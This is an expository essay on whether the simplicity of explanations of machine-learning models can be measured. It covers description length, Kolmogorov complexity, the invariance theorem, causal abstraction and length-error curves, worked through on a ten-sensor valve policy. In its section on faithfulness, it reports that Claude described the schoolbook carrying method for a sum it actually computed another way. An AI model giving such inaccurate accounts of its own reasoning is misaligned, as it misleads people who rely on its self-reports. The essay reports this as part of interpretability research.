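# How simple an explanation of a model's behaviour must be, and whether simplicity can be measured in a principled way

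## What a measure of an explanation's simplicity has to do

A machine-learning model is a system trained to map inputs to outputs, such as a photograph to a label or a stretch of text to the next word. When the outputs are actions, such as moves in a game or commands to a robot arm, researchers call the model a policy. Most current models are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers called weights. An automatic training process adjusts the weights until the outputs are good, and nobody writes down the method that the finished network uses. Someone who wants to know that method, or only to predict what the network will do, needs an explanation. An explanation is a description of the model from which a reader can work out some of what it does, or why.

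An explanation has to be true to the model and simple enough for somebody to use. Researchers have several exact ways to check whether an explanation is true to the model, but no agreed way to measure how simple it is. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) calls this an open question for the field.

Every network has an explanation that contains no errors and leaves nothing out, but is close to useless because it is too long for anyone to read. It is the record of every multiplication and addition the network performs to turn an input into an output. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) calls this record the "straightforward explanation". For a network f and an input x with f(x) = y, it is the trace of the computation of f(x), which is also a formal proof that f(x) = y. A language model such as Claude performs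 billions of computations for every word it writes, according to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025).

Ayonrinde and Jaburi assess the straightforward explanation by the virtues that philosophers of science look for in a theory. They find it accurate, precise and falsifiable, and it gives a full causal chain. But it is not simple, because it compresses nothing, and it predicts nothing new, because it treats every input separately. They attribute its badness to its lack of simplicity. That seems right, but the two failures are connected, because an explanation with no general statement is both long and unhelpful for the next input.

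### Two kinds of faithfulness

Faithfulness is how closely an explanation matches the model. An explanation has behavioural faithfulness if it yields the same outputs as the model. It has what Ayonrinde and Jaburi call explanatory faithfulness if, over some range of inputs, the intermediate values it gives for each layer of the network are also close to the values the network computes there.

An explanation can predict a model's output correctly and still be wrong about how the model produced it. Researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude adds 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. They found two parallel computations. One estimates the rough size of the sum and the other gets the last digit exactly, and they combine to give 95. When asked how it got the answer, Claude described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1. Following that method does give 95, but it isn't how Claude got the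 answer.

An explanation that exactly matches every layer of a model also matches its output, so the simplest explanation that matches every layer can't be simpler than the simplest one that has to match only the output. Any figure for how simple a model's explanation can be is therefore incomplete unless we also say which kind of faithfulness we required, to every layer or only to the output.

### A policy described in bits

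The most developed proposal is to measure simplicity by description length, the number of bits needed to write something down in a fixed language. A bit is the amount of information in a choice between two equally likely options, so picking one of n equally likely messages takes log₂ n bits.

A policy that reads ten on/off sensors and either opens or closes a valve has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible inputs. A lookup table, which lists the action for every input without stating a rule, needs one bit per input, or 1,024 bits in total.

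Now suppose the policy opens the valve when an odd number of sensors are on (the parity of the inputs), except on five patterns, where it does the opposite. This policy has a much shorter description. *Inferring Decision Trees Using the Minimum Description Length Principle* (Quinlan and Rivest, 1989) imagines two people who have the same table of cases, except that one person's copy lacks the last column. The other can send the column as it stands, or send a rule and list the cases where the rule is wrong.

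Naming the five exceptions one at a time would take ten bits each, fifty in all. That is slightly wasteful, because it also transmits an order, and five items have 120 possible orders that make no difference here. There are about 9.3 trillion ways to choose five patterns out of 1,024, and log₂ of that is 43.1 bits. The receiver also has to know that there are five. Quinlan and Rivest's formula for the whole cost, with n cases, k exceptions and an agreed upper limit b on k, is

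log₂(b + 1) + log₂ C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. Exceptions never need to exceed half the cases, since the sender could then state the opposite rule, so b is 512 and the count costs 9 bits. The corrections come to 52 bits. The rule itself might take a dozen characters, or roughly 100 bits, in a programming language that has an operation for parity, and more in a language that lacks one. The total is around 150 bits where the table took 1,024.

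This scheme saves bits only when exceptions are rare. Quinlan and Rivest's small example has fourteen Saturday mornings, nine of which suit some activity. Without a rule, sending the count and positions takes 14.87 bits, while sending each morning's label directly takes 14.

A rule followed by the corrections it needs is a two-part code. The minimum description length (MDL) principle uses such codes to choose between hypotheses. It prefers the hypothesis that minimises L(H) + L(D|H), where L(H) is the length of the hypothesis and L(D|H) is the length of the data when described with the help of the hypothesis. Grünwald explains in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* that any regularity in data can be used to describe the data in fewer symbols, so the amount of compression measures how much regularity one has found. Statisticians use the principle to learn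 about the world from data, but here the data are a model's own outputs and the hypothesis is an explanation of them.

The limiting case is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces an object or computes a function. Grünwald gives the example of a 10,000-bit string made of 0001 repeated 2,500 times, which a one-line loop can print. For a string of coin tosses of the same length, the shortest program will almost certainly just contain the string. No program can find the shortest program for every string, so in practice people establish upper bounds. A 150-bit description of the valve policy shows that its complexity is at most 150 bits in that language, though someone may later find a shorter description.

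Few policies have a short description. There are 2¹⁰²⁴ possible policies on ten sensors and fewer than 2¹⁰¹⁴ descriptions shorter than 1,014 bits, so in any fixed language fewer than one policy in a thousand has a description more than ten bits shorter than the lookup table. Training does not pick policies at random, however, so we cannot tell from this count whether it tends to pick compressible ones.

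A small neural network can implement the same policy with fifteen hidden units between the sensors and the output. Ten of them count the sensors that are on. The first fires if at least one is on, the second if at least two are, and so on. The output unit alternately adds and subtracts these signals, which gives 1 for an odd count and 0 for an even one. The other five hidden units each recognise one exceptional pattern. The network has 181 weights and thresholds. Stored as ordinary 32-bit numbers, they take 5,792 bits, more than five times the lookup table, and the straightforward explanation of a single decision involves 165 multiplications. The parity rule with its five exceptions matches the network's output on every input. But a reader who pictures the rule as "start with the valve closed and flip it once for every sensor that is on" has the steps wrong, because the network counts the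 sensors instead of flipping a value.

### Predicting the model from the explanation

Unlike description length, simulatability is defined in terms of a reader. It is how well a reader who has the explanation can predict the model's output on new inputs. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) gave an early version that applied to the model itself. A person should be able to take the input and the model's parameters and "in *reasonable* time step through every calculation" that leads to the prediction. Lipton noted that this combines two quantities, the size of the model and the amount of computation needed for one prediction. In a decision tree, a flowchart of yes/no tests, the total number of tests can grow much faster than the number on the path that any one case follows.

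Later work treats simulatability as a property of the explanation and measures it by experiment. In *forward* simulation, the reader predicts the model's output on a new input. In *counterfactual* simulation, the reader sees an input and the model's output, then predicts what the model would do if the input were changed. The useful quantity is how much the explanation improves the predictions. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), a predictor sees a question, the model's answer and an altered question, and guesses the model's answer to the altered question, first without the explanation and then with it.

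Raw scores mislead without that comparison, because a high score can come from what the reader already knows or from information the explanation leaks. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) used language models as the readers and had them predict the outputs of text classifiers, on test cases balanced so that the classifier was wrong half the time. A reader that always gave the correct label would score 0.5. Readers given only the task description and the class names, with no explanation, scored above 0.7 on several datasets, apparently because they made many of the same mistakes as the classifier. Real explanations added little. Hiding the class names behind labels such as "Class 1" removed that advantage, but then a sham explanation that only revealed which name each label stood for outscored every genuine method.

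*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) treats simulatability as a special case of behavioural faithfulness in which the predictor must be a person or a language model standing in for one. Simulatability does not test whether an explanation matches the model's inner steps. A reader using the schoolbook method of addition would predict Claude's sums very well, even if Claude adds in a different way.

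### Why researchers want a number

Even if simulatability is what matters in the end, a measure of simplicity is still needed, first because testing every explanation on readers would take too long. It takes a few hours of human effort to understand the circuits that Anthropic's method finds for a prompt of only tens of words, and those circuits capture a fraction of the computation. Explaining large models therefore depends on programs that search for explanations, and such a program needs a score it can compute for each candidate. Quinlan and Rivest had the same problem with decision trees. There were far too many trees to examine, so their program used MDL to decide which branches to keep. *On quantitative aspects of model interpretability* (Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez, 2020) proposes metrics for a more modest purpose. They are intended to narrow the candidate explanations to a few,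 which people then judge.

Researchers also need to compare existing explanations. Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite two teams that studied networks trained on the same algorithmic task and gave contradictory accounts of the mechanism, both of which looked valid. With an agreed measure of simplicity, researchers could plot each account's accuracy against its simplicity and see whether either is better on both. If one were, that would not prove it true, but it would give researchers a reason other than taste to prefer it.

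A measure of simplicity also has to provide a scale on which to set a threshold for when an explanation is good enough. Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest that the length of an explanation a human can understand should grow more slowly than the number of parameters in the model and should not depend on the number of possible inputs. This rules out lookup tables and copies of the weights, but little else. An explanation whose length grows as the 0.9th power of the parameter count satisfies the condition, yet for a model with a trillion parameters it would be about 63 billion symbols long.

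### Three questions that are easy to confuse

How simple a faithful explanation of a model can be depends on the model, the kind and degree of faithfulness required, and the language the explanation is written in, but not on the reader. For the valve policy, an explanation that matches every output takes about 150 bits. Dropping the exceptions leaves a 100-bit rule that matches the policy's output on 1,019 of the 1,024 patterns.

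How simple an explanation must be for a particular reader and purpose can't be determined from the model alone. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that the best explanation depends on the concepts a reader starts with and on what the reader wants to do. An operator who wants a rough idea of when the valve opens can ignore the five exceptions, while a safety inspector may care only about those. Lipton concedes that "reasonable time" is subjective, but adds that human cognition is limited enough for the ambiguity to span only a few orders of magnitude. The standard is therefore still usable, but it doesn't make any type of model inherently simple, since a deep enough decision tree is harder to follow than a compact neural network.

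There is some reason to hope that one measure can serve for both. Compression works by finding regularities, which also let a reader predict new cases, and the psychological studies that Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez draw on found that people favour explanations that are simple and apply broadly. But plausible measures of simplicity disagree, even on small examples. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish parsimony, which counts the entities in an explanation, from description length and from Kolmogorov complexity, and they admit that it is often unclear what counts as one entity. Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez propose "effective complexity", which is the smallest number of input features one must hold fixed for the expected error to stay below a chosen tolerance while the rest vary. For the valve policy that number is ten out of ten on almost every pattern, since the prediction is no better than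 chance if even one sensor is unknown. Parity is therefore as complex as a policy can be on this measure, although it is among the simplest on description length.

The shortest description is also not always the one a person would want. The shortest code for the five exceptions is a number between one and 9.3 trillion, which gives their position in an agreed ordering of all possible sets of five patterns. Anyone at the valve would rather have a plain list of the five patterns, even though it is seven bits longer.

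## Description length and the language a description is written in

Some philosophers hold that to understand something is to have a short description from which one can recover the details. If description length tracked understanding in general, as they claim, adding seven bits to make a description readable would be a minor drawback.

### Understanding as compression

*Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) uses compression to decide when a pattern is really present in data. Its examples are six pictures, each with ten rows of ninety dots. One program printed all six as alternating runs of ten black and ten white dots, adding a different amount of random noise to each. Sending a picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. A nearly clean picture has a much shorter description, which gives the rule for the runs and lists the dots that break it. Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data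 is shorter than the dot-by-dot version, "whether or not anyone can concoct it".

He also deals with the obvious cheat of naming the pictures A to F and sending a single letter. He replies that a system of description has to be general, and that a system with a name for every possible 900-dot picture needs names 900 bits long.

The test is close for the two pictures with 25% noise. If 225 dots break the rule, Quinlan and Rivest's code for exceptions needs about 734 bits to list them. That leaves 166 bits for the rule, or roughly twenty characters of ordinary text. So the picture contains a real pattern if the language can express "bands of ten" in that space. In a wordier language this description fails the test, although anyone looking at the picture sees the bands.

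Dennett knew that an observer's ability to see the pattern depends on the format. The bands are obvious because human vision is equipped to detect edges. If someone rewrites the same 900 bits as hexadecimal digits, each standing for four dots, the groups of four do not line up with the bands of ten, and a reader sees only a jumble. He took this to be a fact about observers, and held that the pattern is there even when they cannot see it.

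Wilkenfeld (2019), in *Understanding as Compression*, turned the idea into a definition, by which one person understands a thing better than another to the extent that the first can generate more useful information about it from an accurate and shorter description. His example is a logician who can't recite a proof of twenty or thirty steps but can rebuild it from a few facts and rules, whereas a student who has memorised the proof is lost if he forgets one line. Gładziejewski (2025), in *Real patterns, the predictive mind, and the cognitive construction*, extends the view by describing human learning itself as the extraction of Dennett's patterns from the senses.

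Some compression doesn't improve understanding. If a proof contains a run of similar symbols, a rule for that run shortens the proof but explains nothing. Wilkenfeld replies that only compression a person could use counts as understanding. The philosopher Paul Humphreys points to another case, in which all the connectives of elementary logic are built from one, the Sheffer stroke ("not both"). The resulting system is more unified than the usual one but much harder to understand. Wilkenfeld similarly replies that most people can only memorise proofs in that system, so it compresses nothing for them. Both replies seem reasonable, but they make the relevant language the one in a person's head. A count of bits in some programming language is then evidence about understanding only to the extent that lengths in the two languages agree.

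Suppose a quadratic curve with some scatter produced 22 data points, and a tenth-degree polynomial happens to fit them closely. Describing the points takes 11 numbers with the polynomial and 25 with the quadratic and its errors. Wilkenfeld concedes that, on his account, the polynomial gives more understanding of those 22 points, but he says the quadratic gives more once we also care about future data. So when we explain a model, we have to settle the set of inputs before we compare the lengths of explanations.

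McAllister (2026), in *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?*, objects that any data set splits into a pattern and a remainder in infinitely many ways. In one set of sea-surface heights, oceanographers find an ellipsoid that they attribute to the Earth's rotation, broad hills and valleys that they attribute to uneven gravity, and local variations due to tides, currents and weather. The simpler patterns leave larger remainders. McAllister concludes that economy of description can't identify which patterns correspond to structures in the world. The objection is weaker against an explanation that only has to match a model's outputs, because we can still rank the splits by the total length of pattern and remainder. It is serious if the explanation also has to match the model's inner steps, because several different rules may each save bits, and the savings don't show which of them the network follows.

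### The invariance theorem

Wilkenfeld remarks that the choice of language makes little difference if the language is expressive enough and the data rich enough. Such remarks rest on the invariance theorem, which Solomonoff, Kolmogorov and Chaitin proved independently in the 1960s.

Take two general-purpose programming languages, U and V, and let K_U(x) be the length of the shortest U program that produces the object x. Then there is a number c, which depends on the two languages but not on x, such that for every x

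K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + c.

The proof uses an interpreter for V written in U, which is a program that reads any V program and runs it. If the interpreter is c bits long, putting it in front of the shortest V program for x gives a U program that produces x and is K_V(x) + c bits long. The shortest U program for x can't be longer than that. Exchanging U and V gives the same inequality in the other direction, with a constant c′ that is the length of an interpreter for U written in V.

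Suppose each interpreter takes 10,000 bits, or 1,250 characters. If an object's shortest description is a billion bits long, changing the language alters that length by at most a thousandth of one per cent. The valve policy with ten sensors has a 150-bit description in one language, so the theorem guarantees a description of at most 10,150 bits in the other. But any sensible language can express any policy on ten sensors as a lookup table in little more than 1,024 bits, so with interpreters of this size the theorem gives no information about such policies.

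Comparisons between explanations are even less reliable, because they depend on both constants. If one explanation is shorter than another in U by more than c + c′ bits, it is also shorter in V. If the difference is smaller, the order may reverse. Here c + c′ is 20,000 bits, about a page of text, and many explanations that people can use are shorter than that in total.

One can even design a language in which a chosen policy has a one-bit description. The language reserves the program "0" for that policy and puts a 1 in front of every other program, which makes each of them one bit longer. Dennett's reply about names also applies here, because there are only two one-bit programs, so a language can favour very few policies in this way. Researchers can guard against rigging by fixing the language before they look at the model, but they still have to decide which language to use.

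### Parity with and without exclusive-or

The exclusive-or of two statements, written ⊕, is true when exactly one of them is true. In a language with this operation, the parity of ten sensors can be written as x₁ ⊕ x₂ ⊕ … ⊕ x₁₀, where each sensor appears once.

The formula is much longer if it can use only *and*, *or* and *not*. The parity of two sensors is then "(x₁ and not x₂) or (x₂ and not x₁)", which mentions sensors four times. For more sensors, one can split them into two groups and combine the groups' parities in the same way, but each group's formula then appears twice. Three sensors take 10 mentions, five take 28 and ten take 112.

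Perhaps a cleverer formula would do better, but not by much. V. M. Khrapchenko proved in 1971 that at least 100 mentions are necessary. Let A be a set of inputs on which a formula gives 0 and B a set on which it gives 1. Let E be the number of pairs, one input from A and one from B, that differ in exactly one sensor. Khrapchenko's bound is

number of mentions ≥ E² / (|A| × |B|).

For parity, A can be all 512 inputs with an even number of sensors on, and B all 512 with an odd number. Flipping any one of the ten sensors turns an even input into an odd one, so E is 512 × 10 = 5,120, and the bound is 5,120² / 512² = 100.

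The proof builds the formula up from its parts. If the formula is a single sensor, each input in A has at most one partner in B, and the reverse, so E is no greater than |A| or |B| and the bound is at most 1. If the formula is "g or h", both g and h give 0 on all of A, and on each input in B at least one of them gives 1. So B splits into a part B₁ that g handles and a part B₂ that h handles, with E₁ and E₂ pairs. For any positive numbers,

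(E₁ + E₂)² / (|B₁| + |B₂|) ≤ E₁² / |B₁| + E₂² / |B₂|.

The bound for the whole is therefore at most the sum of the bounds for g and h, and the number of mentions in the whole is the sum of the mentions in g and h. The argument for *and* is the same with A and B swapped, and *not* only swaps A and B.

A plain binary code for the 112-mention formula takes about 820 bits. It uses one bit for each of the 223 items to mark it as a connective or a sensor, one bit for each of the 111 connectives to distinguish *and* from *or*, and 4.3 bits for each sensor mention to identify the sensor and whether it is negated. Corrections for the valve policy's five exceptions add 52 bits. The policy's full description is therefore about 85% as long as its lookup table in this language, compared with about 15% in a language with a parity operation.

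With n sensors the formulas grow as n² instead of n, so the gap widens as sensors are added. This doesn't contradict the invariance theorem, because the formulas are not a general-purpose language: they don't allow us to define an abbreviation and reuse it. If we allow definitions, we can define exclusive-or once, with four mentions, and then use it nine times. The only extra length is then the definition itself, a small instance of the theorem's constant, and it is the same for ten sensors as for ten thousand.

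A change of language can also reverse a ranking. "At least one sensor is on" takes ten mentions with *or*, while parity takes at least 100. If every formula has to be an exclusive-or of products, where a product is a group of sensors joined by *and*, parity takes only ten mentions, but "at least one sensor is on" needs all 1,023 possible products, with 5,120 mentions between them. Which policy is simpler therefore depends on which operations are chosen as basic, and experiments are needed to find out which ones people treat as basic.

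### No program finds every shortest description

Even in a fixed general-purpose language, no program can compute the length of the shortest description of every object. Suppose one could. We could then write a second program that goes through all strings in order and prints the first whose shortest description is longer than a million bits. Such a string exists because there are infinitely many strings but only finitely many programs of a million bits or fewer. The second program consists of the first program, a short loop and the number one million, which takes 20 bits to write. If its total length is less than a million bits, it describes the string in fewer bits than the string's shortest description, which is impossible. If it is longer, we can raise the limit until it exceeds the program's length, because each extra digit multiplies the limit by ten and adds only a few bits to the program.

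Failing to find a short explanation of a model doesn't prove that none exists. Restricting the language of explanations helps in principle. A formula on ten sensors always gives an answer, so one could try all the formulas in order of length. In practice, there are far too many formulas with a hundred mentions of sensors to try them all.

### Compositional description length

Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, propose a measure with a separate term for its dependence on the reader. They represent a network as a diagram in which each box is a component that computes some function, and wires show where its output goes. The same network has many such diagrams, because boxes can be merged or divided, and a good explanation starts with choosing a good one.

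An interpretation then assigns an explanation in human terms to each box. Each explanation has to agree with the one someone would give from the box's behaviour alone, which prevents a researcher from attaching labels that don't fit. Gauderis and colleagues also require enough detail to reconstruct the function of every box to within a chosen tolerance, which is stricter than matching the network's final output. They start from the two-part code. But a network's function is known exactly and contains no noise, so instead of adding the two lengths together, they fix the tolerance and look for the shortest explanation that meets it.

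The length they assign to an interpretation is

L(D) + Σ L(f) + L(I),

where D is the diagram, f runs over the functions of its boxes, and I is the method for turning those functions into human terms. They call the first two terms together the representation complexity. It depends on the network, the diagram and the code, and a computer can calculate it. L(I) is the interpretation complexity. They describe it as a "subjective alignment cost" that grows with the gap between the components and the concepts the reader already has.

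They prove that this sum is an upper bound on the length of the shortest description of the explanation itself. The proof has two steps. The explanation is what one gets by applying I to the network's function, so its shortest description is no longer than a description of I plus a description of the function. And a description of the function is no longer than descriptions of all its parts plus the wiring. (Strictly, each step also needs a few bits of instructions for putting the pieces together, which is again a constant that depends on the language.)

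Their worked example is a small classifier that reads 64 numbers and scores two animals and two colours. They count 8 bits for each weight and 16 for each box or wire. Drawn as a single box, the classifier has 256 weights and takes 2,096 bits to describe. A second diagram sends some of the inputs through a shared bottleneck that feeds both an animal part and a colour part. It has 208 weights and takes 1,824 bits. A third diagram removes the connection from the bottleneck to the colour part, which leaves 200 weights and 1,744 bits.

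Gauderis and colleagues say that the exact number of bits assigned to each part matters less than the direction of the inequality. This holds for the second and third diagrams, because the third has fewer weights and fewer boxes and wires, so it is shorter whatever numbers are used. The comparison with the single box depends on the numbers. The third diagram has 56 fewer weights than the single box, which saves 448 bits, but six more boxes and wires. If each of those takes 75 bits or more, the single box is the shortest of the three.

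The proposed parsimony criterion tests whether a new diagram is an improvement. The new diagram gives a shorter total if and only if representation complexity falls by at least as much as interpretation complexity rises. This follows directly from the definition. However, the criterion compares two upper bounds, and lowering an upper bound doesn't guarantee that the explanation itself has become shorter.

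The criterion also includes interpretation complexity, which nobody has measured. In the example, they state that separating colour from animal doesn't raise it, which is plausible, but they give no figure. Elsewhere they warn that a change may shorten the representation by replacing components that match human concepts with ones that don't. An 80-bit saving, such as the one in the last step, would be outweighed if the new parts took 81 more bits to interpret.

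They offer a way to avoid measuring interpretation complexity each time. They call a code comonotonic if a diagram with a shorter representation than another is never harder to interpret. Under such a code, every compression satisfies the criterion. But to know that a code is comonotonic, we would need to know how diagrams rank by difficulty of interpretation. A ranking is easier to obtain than a number of bits, but it still requires measuring readers. So we can apply the criterion without measuring interpretation complexity only where we have independent reason to think it hasn't risen, and for most changes to a large network we don't yet have such a reason.

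A conjecture that Ayonrinde and Jaburi call explanatory optimism is supposed to fill the gap. Roughly, if a system has implicit explanatory knowledge, then people can understand most of its important behaviour, at least within some class of complexity. The idea is that a model succeeds by exploiting regularities in the world, often the same ones that underlie human concepts, so compression would tend to isolate parts that people recognise. Gauderis and colleagues build this expectation into the code by giving shorter descriptions to sparse, low-dimensional or hierarchical structures. They point to several existing methods in which compression has yielded interpretable parts, and note that their formal results don't assume the conjecture. They argue that if the conjecture fails for some network, we will be able to tell because no compression will succeed. That seems too hopeful, because an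 inadequate search could also fail to find a successful compression.

A separate argument that the diagrams needn't become unmanageable is that any function a computer can calculate efficiently breaks down into a polynomial number of parts, each depending on a few variables. For example, the parity of ten bits breaks down into nine exclusive-ors of two inputs each. But a polynomial number of parts may still be billions, and the individual parts may not be meaningful to a person.

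### Why the translation has to count

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) gives a strong reason to keep the interpretation term even before anyone has found a way to measure it. The paper studies causal abstraction, a common way to test whether a network carries out a proposed algorithm. Researchers need a translation that locates each of the algorithm's intermediate variables in the network's internal activity. They then run the network on two inputs, copy the part of the activity that stands for one variable from the second run into the first, and let the first run finish. The swap counts as a success if the output is what the algorithm would give with that variable changed.

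Most researchers allow only linear translations, which amount to rotating the space of activity before reading off the variables, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this limit. Sutter and colleagues proved that without it, any algorithm for a task matches any network that solves the task, under a few conditions. The inputs must be countable, the network must have enough room for the algorithm's variables in the right order, and every layer must keep all inputs distinct and be able to lead to every possible output.

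The idea of the proof is that if a layer's activity differs for every input, a complicated enough translation can recognise the input, calculate the value the algorithm's variable would have, and present that value as if the layer had already represented it. When the test replaces the value, the translation can select activity that leads to the output the algorithm requires, so the translation itself is then carrying out the algorithm.

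These conditions can fail. Apart from the exceptions, any two inputs with the same number of sensors on produce identical hidden activity in the small network for the valve policy. No translation, however elaborate, can recover the parity of the first five sensors from that activity, so we can rule out the account in which the network flips a value once per sensor. Accounts are harder to rule out this way for large language models. Sutter and colleagues show that transformers, the usual design for such models, almost surely keep all inputs distinct when their weights are still random, if one ignores rounding.

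Their experiments go further than the theorem, because they include networks that can't do the task. In one task, a sentence introduces two people, one gives something to the other, and the model must name the recipient. The proposed algorithm has a single intermediate variable, the order in which the names recur. The researchers tested Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million weights. With a flexible non-linear translation, the algorithm perfectly matched models of every size even when their weights were random. The largest model began to learn the task only around training step 3,000, yet an eight-layer translation gave a near-perfect match from the start. With linear translations, the match roughly followed the model's performance on the task and came close to perfect only once the model was fully trained.

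Not every attempt succeeded. On a task about whether pairs of vectors are equal, an algorithm that copies the first vector and then computes the answer scored about 50% with every kind of translation. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the limited capacity of the translation they trained.

An explanation of this kind therefore consists of the algorithm and the translation, and its length has to include both. Otherwise one could make any explanation short by moving its contents into the translation. With the valve policy, the algorithm could be "look up the action", and the translation could contain all 1,024 entries. According to a research brief from the Santa Fe Institute, the philosopher Tyler Millhouse raises the same difficulty for Dennett, that compressibility does not account for how we interpret the data as showing the pattern.

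Even a linear translation takes many bits to describe. The network in the vector task has 16 units per layer, and a rotation in 16 dimensions has 120 free numbers. At 8 bits each, that is 960 bits, while the algorithm can be written in about twenty characters. A ban on non-linear translations is in effect a very crude measure of description length, which counts rotations as zero bits and rules out everything else. Counting the actual bits would give a graded measure, but the count depends on the language, and a language that describes matrices briefly will favour linear translations.

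Researchers met the same problem earlier with probes, small models trained to read a particular fact from a network's activity. A powerful probe may learn the fact itself instead of reading it from the network. Some researchers controlled for the probe's capacity to memorise, others plotted its accuracy against its complexity, and Voita and Titov evaluated probes by minimum description length. Sutter and colleagues say the debate was never resolved and recommend choosing case by case.

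They also report a check that doesn't require deciding how much each part of a description adds to its length. They trained the translation on sentences with one set of names, and it failed on sentences with another. A translation that had found where the model represents the order of the names should have worked with the new names too.

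## How much length a given faithfulness costs

Once we have fixed a language and counted the translation, we can ask how much shorter an explanation becomes if it may be wrong on some inputs. For the valve policy, leaving out the five exceptions shortens the description from about 150 bits to 100 and loses little accuracy. To go below 100 bits we have to give up the parity rule, and accuracy then falls sharply. The best replacement we know is "always closed", followed by a list of some patterns on which the valve opens. A list of eight such patterns takes 74 bits, and the description is still wrong on 49% of patterns.

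A length-error curve shows the shortest explanation length for each tolerated error. On the valve policy's curve, the error drops sharply at a length of about 100 bits.

### The length-error curve

If we write a policy's outputs in an agreed order of the inputs, the policy becomes a string x of N bits, where N is 1,024 for ten sensors. An explanation that gives an output for every input is another such string, y. Let d(x, y) be the fraction of positions where the two differ, and C(y) the Kolmogorov complexity of y. Vereshchagin and Vitányi, in *Rate Distortion and Denoising of Individual Data Using Kolmogorov complexity*, define the curve as

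r_x(δ) = min { C(y) : d(x, y) ≤ δ }.

They call this the rate-distortion function of x. Claude Shannon's original rate-distortion theory describes how many bits a sender needs if the receiver tolerates some errors. Shannon's curve is an average over all the messages a random source might produce, whereas this one is for the single string x.

Kolmogorov's structure function is a close relative. Suppose we may use α bits to describe a set S of strings that contains x. The structure function gives the size of the smallest such set, on a logarithmic scale:

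h_x(α) = min { log₂|S| : x ∈ S, C(S) ≤ α }.

For the valve policy, "parity with exactly five exceptions" takes about 109 bits and describes a set of 9.3 trillion policies, so picking out the right one takes another 43 bits. This is a two-part code, and its total length, α + h_x(α), can't fall below C(x), apart from small terms. When the total reaches C(x), the description of the set contains all the regularity in x, and *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* calls what remains "purely accidental, random, noise".

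To get from the structure function to the length-error curve, we take S to be all the strings within error δ of some y. There are about 2^(N·H(δ)) of them, where

H(δ) = δ log₂(1/δ) + (1 − δ) log₂(1/(1 − δ)).

Vereshchagin and Vitányi prove that, for sets of this kind, the two curves are the same up to a change of scale and a term that grows only as log N.

They also prove that a single string's curve can have almost any shape. In one of their examples, an explanation about 8% as long as the string is wrong on a sixth of the positions, and a slightly shorter one is wrong on a third. So we can't assume that a small increase in length always gives a small increase in accuracy.

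A bend in the curve can also show where the regularity ends. Vereshchagin and Vitányi describe an experiment on a noisy picture of a cross, using an ordinary compression method in place of Kolmogorov complexity. Reproducing the noisy picture exactly took about 3,100 bits. The best description of about 250 bits differed from the original clean cross in only three dots, and the extra bits in longer descriptions mostly reproduced noise. Finding these descriptions is hard even with a real compressor, and *Approximating Rate-Distortion Graphs of Individual Data* searches for them with a genetic algorithm. When the data are a policy's outputs, the bend is a natural place to stop lengthening the explanation, unless the reader cares about the exceptions.

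### What zero error requires

*The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) applies the same idea to AI models. It defines an explanation of a model f as a simpler function g with the same kinds of input and output. The explanation error function ε_f(k) is the smallest error achievable by an explanation of at most k bits. The explanation complexity function κ_f(δ) describes the same curve with the axes swapped, giving the smallest number of bits needed for an error of at most δ.

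Rao's complexity gap theorem states that if the Kolmogorov complexity K(g) is less than K(f) by more than a small constant, then g and f differ on at least one input. If they agreed on every input, the shortest program for g would also compute f, so K(f) couldn't be larger than K(g).

The theorem is correct, but it follows almost directly from the definition of K. It compares the explanation with the shortest program for the model's behaviour, which may be far shorter than the model itself. The valve network's weights take nearly forty times as many bits as a description that matches all its outputs, so the theorem doesn't rule out very large simplifications with no error. Rao gives only an upper bound on K(f), based on the number of weights. In a later theorem in the same paper, Rao treats this bound as an estimate of K(f) and concludes that error must rise with the size of the model. The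 valve network is a counterexample to that conclusion.

Rao also claims that any explanation shorter than K(f) has a positive average error. This is false if some inputs never occur. Suppose a policy has twenty on/off sensors, the first of which is always off in practice. The policy outputs the parity of the other nineteen when the first is off, and otherwise takes its output from a fixed table of 524,288 coin tosses. K(f) is then almost certainly more than half a million bits, yet the parity rule has zero average error and takes about 100 bits. Rao's proof handles such cases by adding "the information needed to correct the values" on the inputs that never occur, but does not account for the length of that correction, which here is almost the whole description of the policy.

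Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, prove another zero-error result, which also takes account of how well the model performs. Their model gives each possible answer y to an input x a probability Q(y|x), and a completely faithful explanation e lets a reader calculate these probabilities to any precision. The reader can then encode the correct answer in about −log₂ Q(y|x) bits, which is few if the model thought it likely. The explanation and the encoded answer together describe y to anyone who has x, so, apart from small terms,

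length of e − log₂ Q(y|x) ≥ C(y|x),

where C(y|x) is the length of the shortest program that turns x into y. They conclude that in a complex environment a good model can't have an explanation that is both short and completely faithful.

The inequality is sound, but it requires a much shorter explanation than this conclusion suggests. C(y|x) is never much greater than the length of y, because a program can contain the answer. The inequality therefore requires about one bit of explanation for a yes/no policy, and at most about a page for a chatbot that gives one-page answers. Suzuki and Wang note that they treat only complete faithfulness and leave explanations with some error to future work.

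### The claim about regulation

Rao concludes that no regulatory framework can combine unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can understand and negligible error. Rao argues that a powerful enough model has a K(f) beyond human limits, so any explanation within those limits has some error, and that this error "becomes non-negligible" as the gap widens.

The second step doesn't follow. The bound Rao uses is on the worst-case error (the largest disagreement on any input), and it equals the smallest possible difference between the model's output and some other output. This bound doesn't depend on the gap. For a yes/no policy it is 1 whether the explanation is wrong on one input in a trillion or on half of them. If the outputs are real numbers, it is zero. Rao also assumes that unrestricted capabilities bring unlimited complexity, which needs its own argument.

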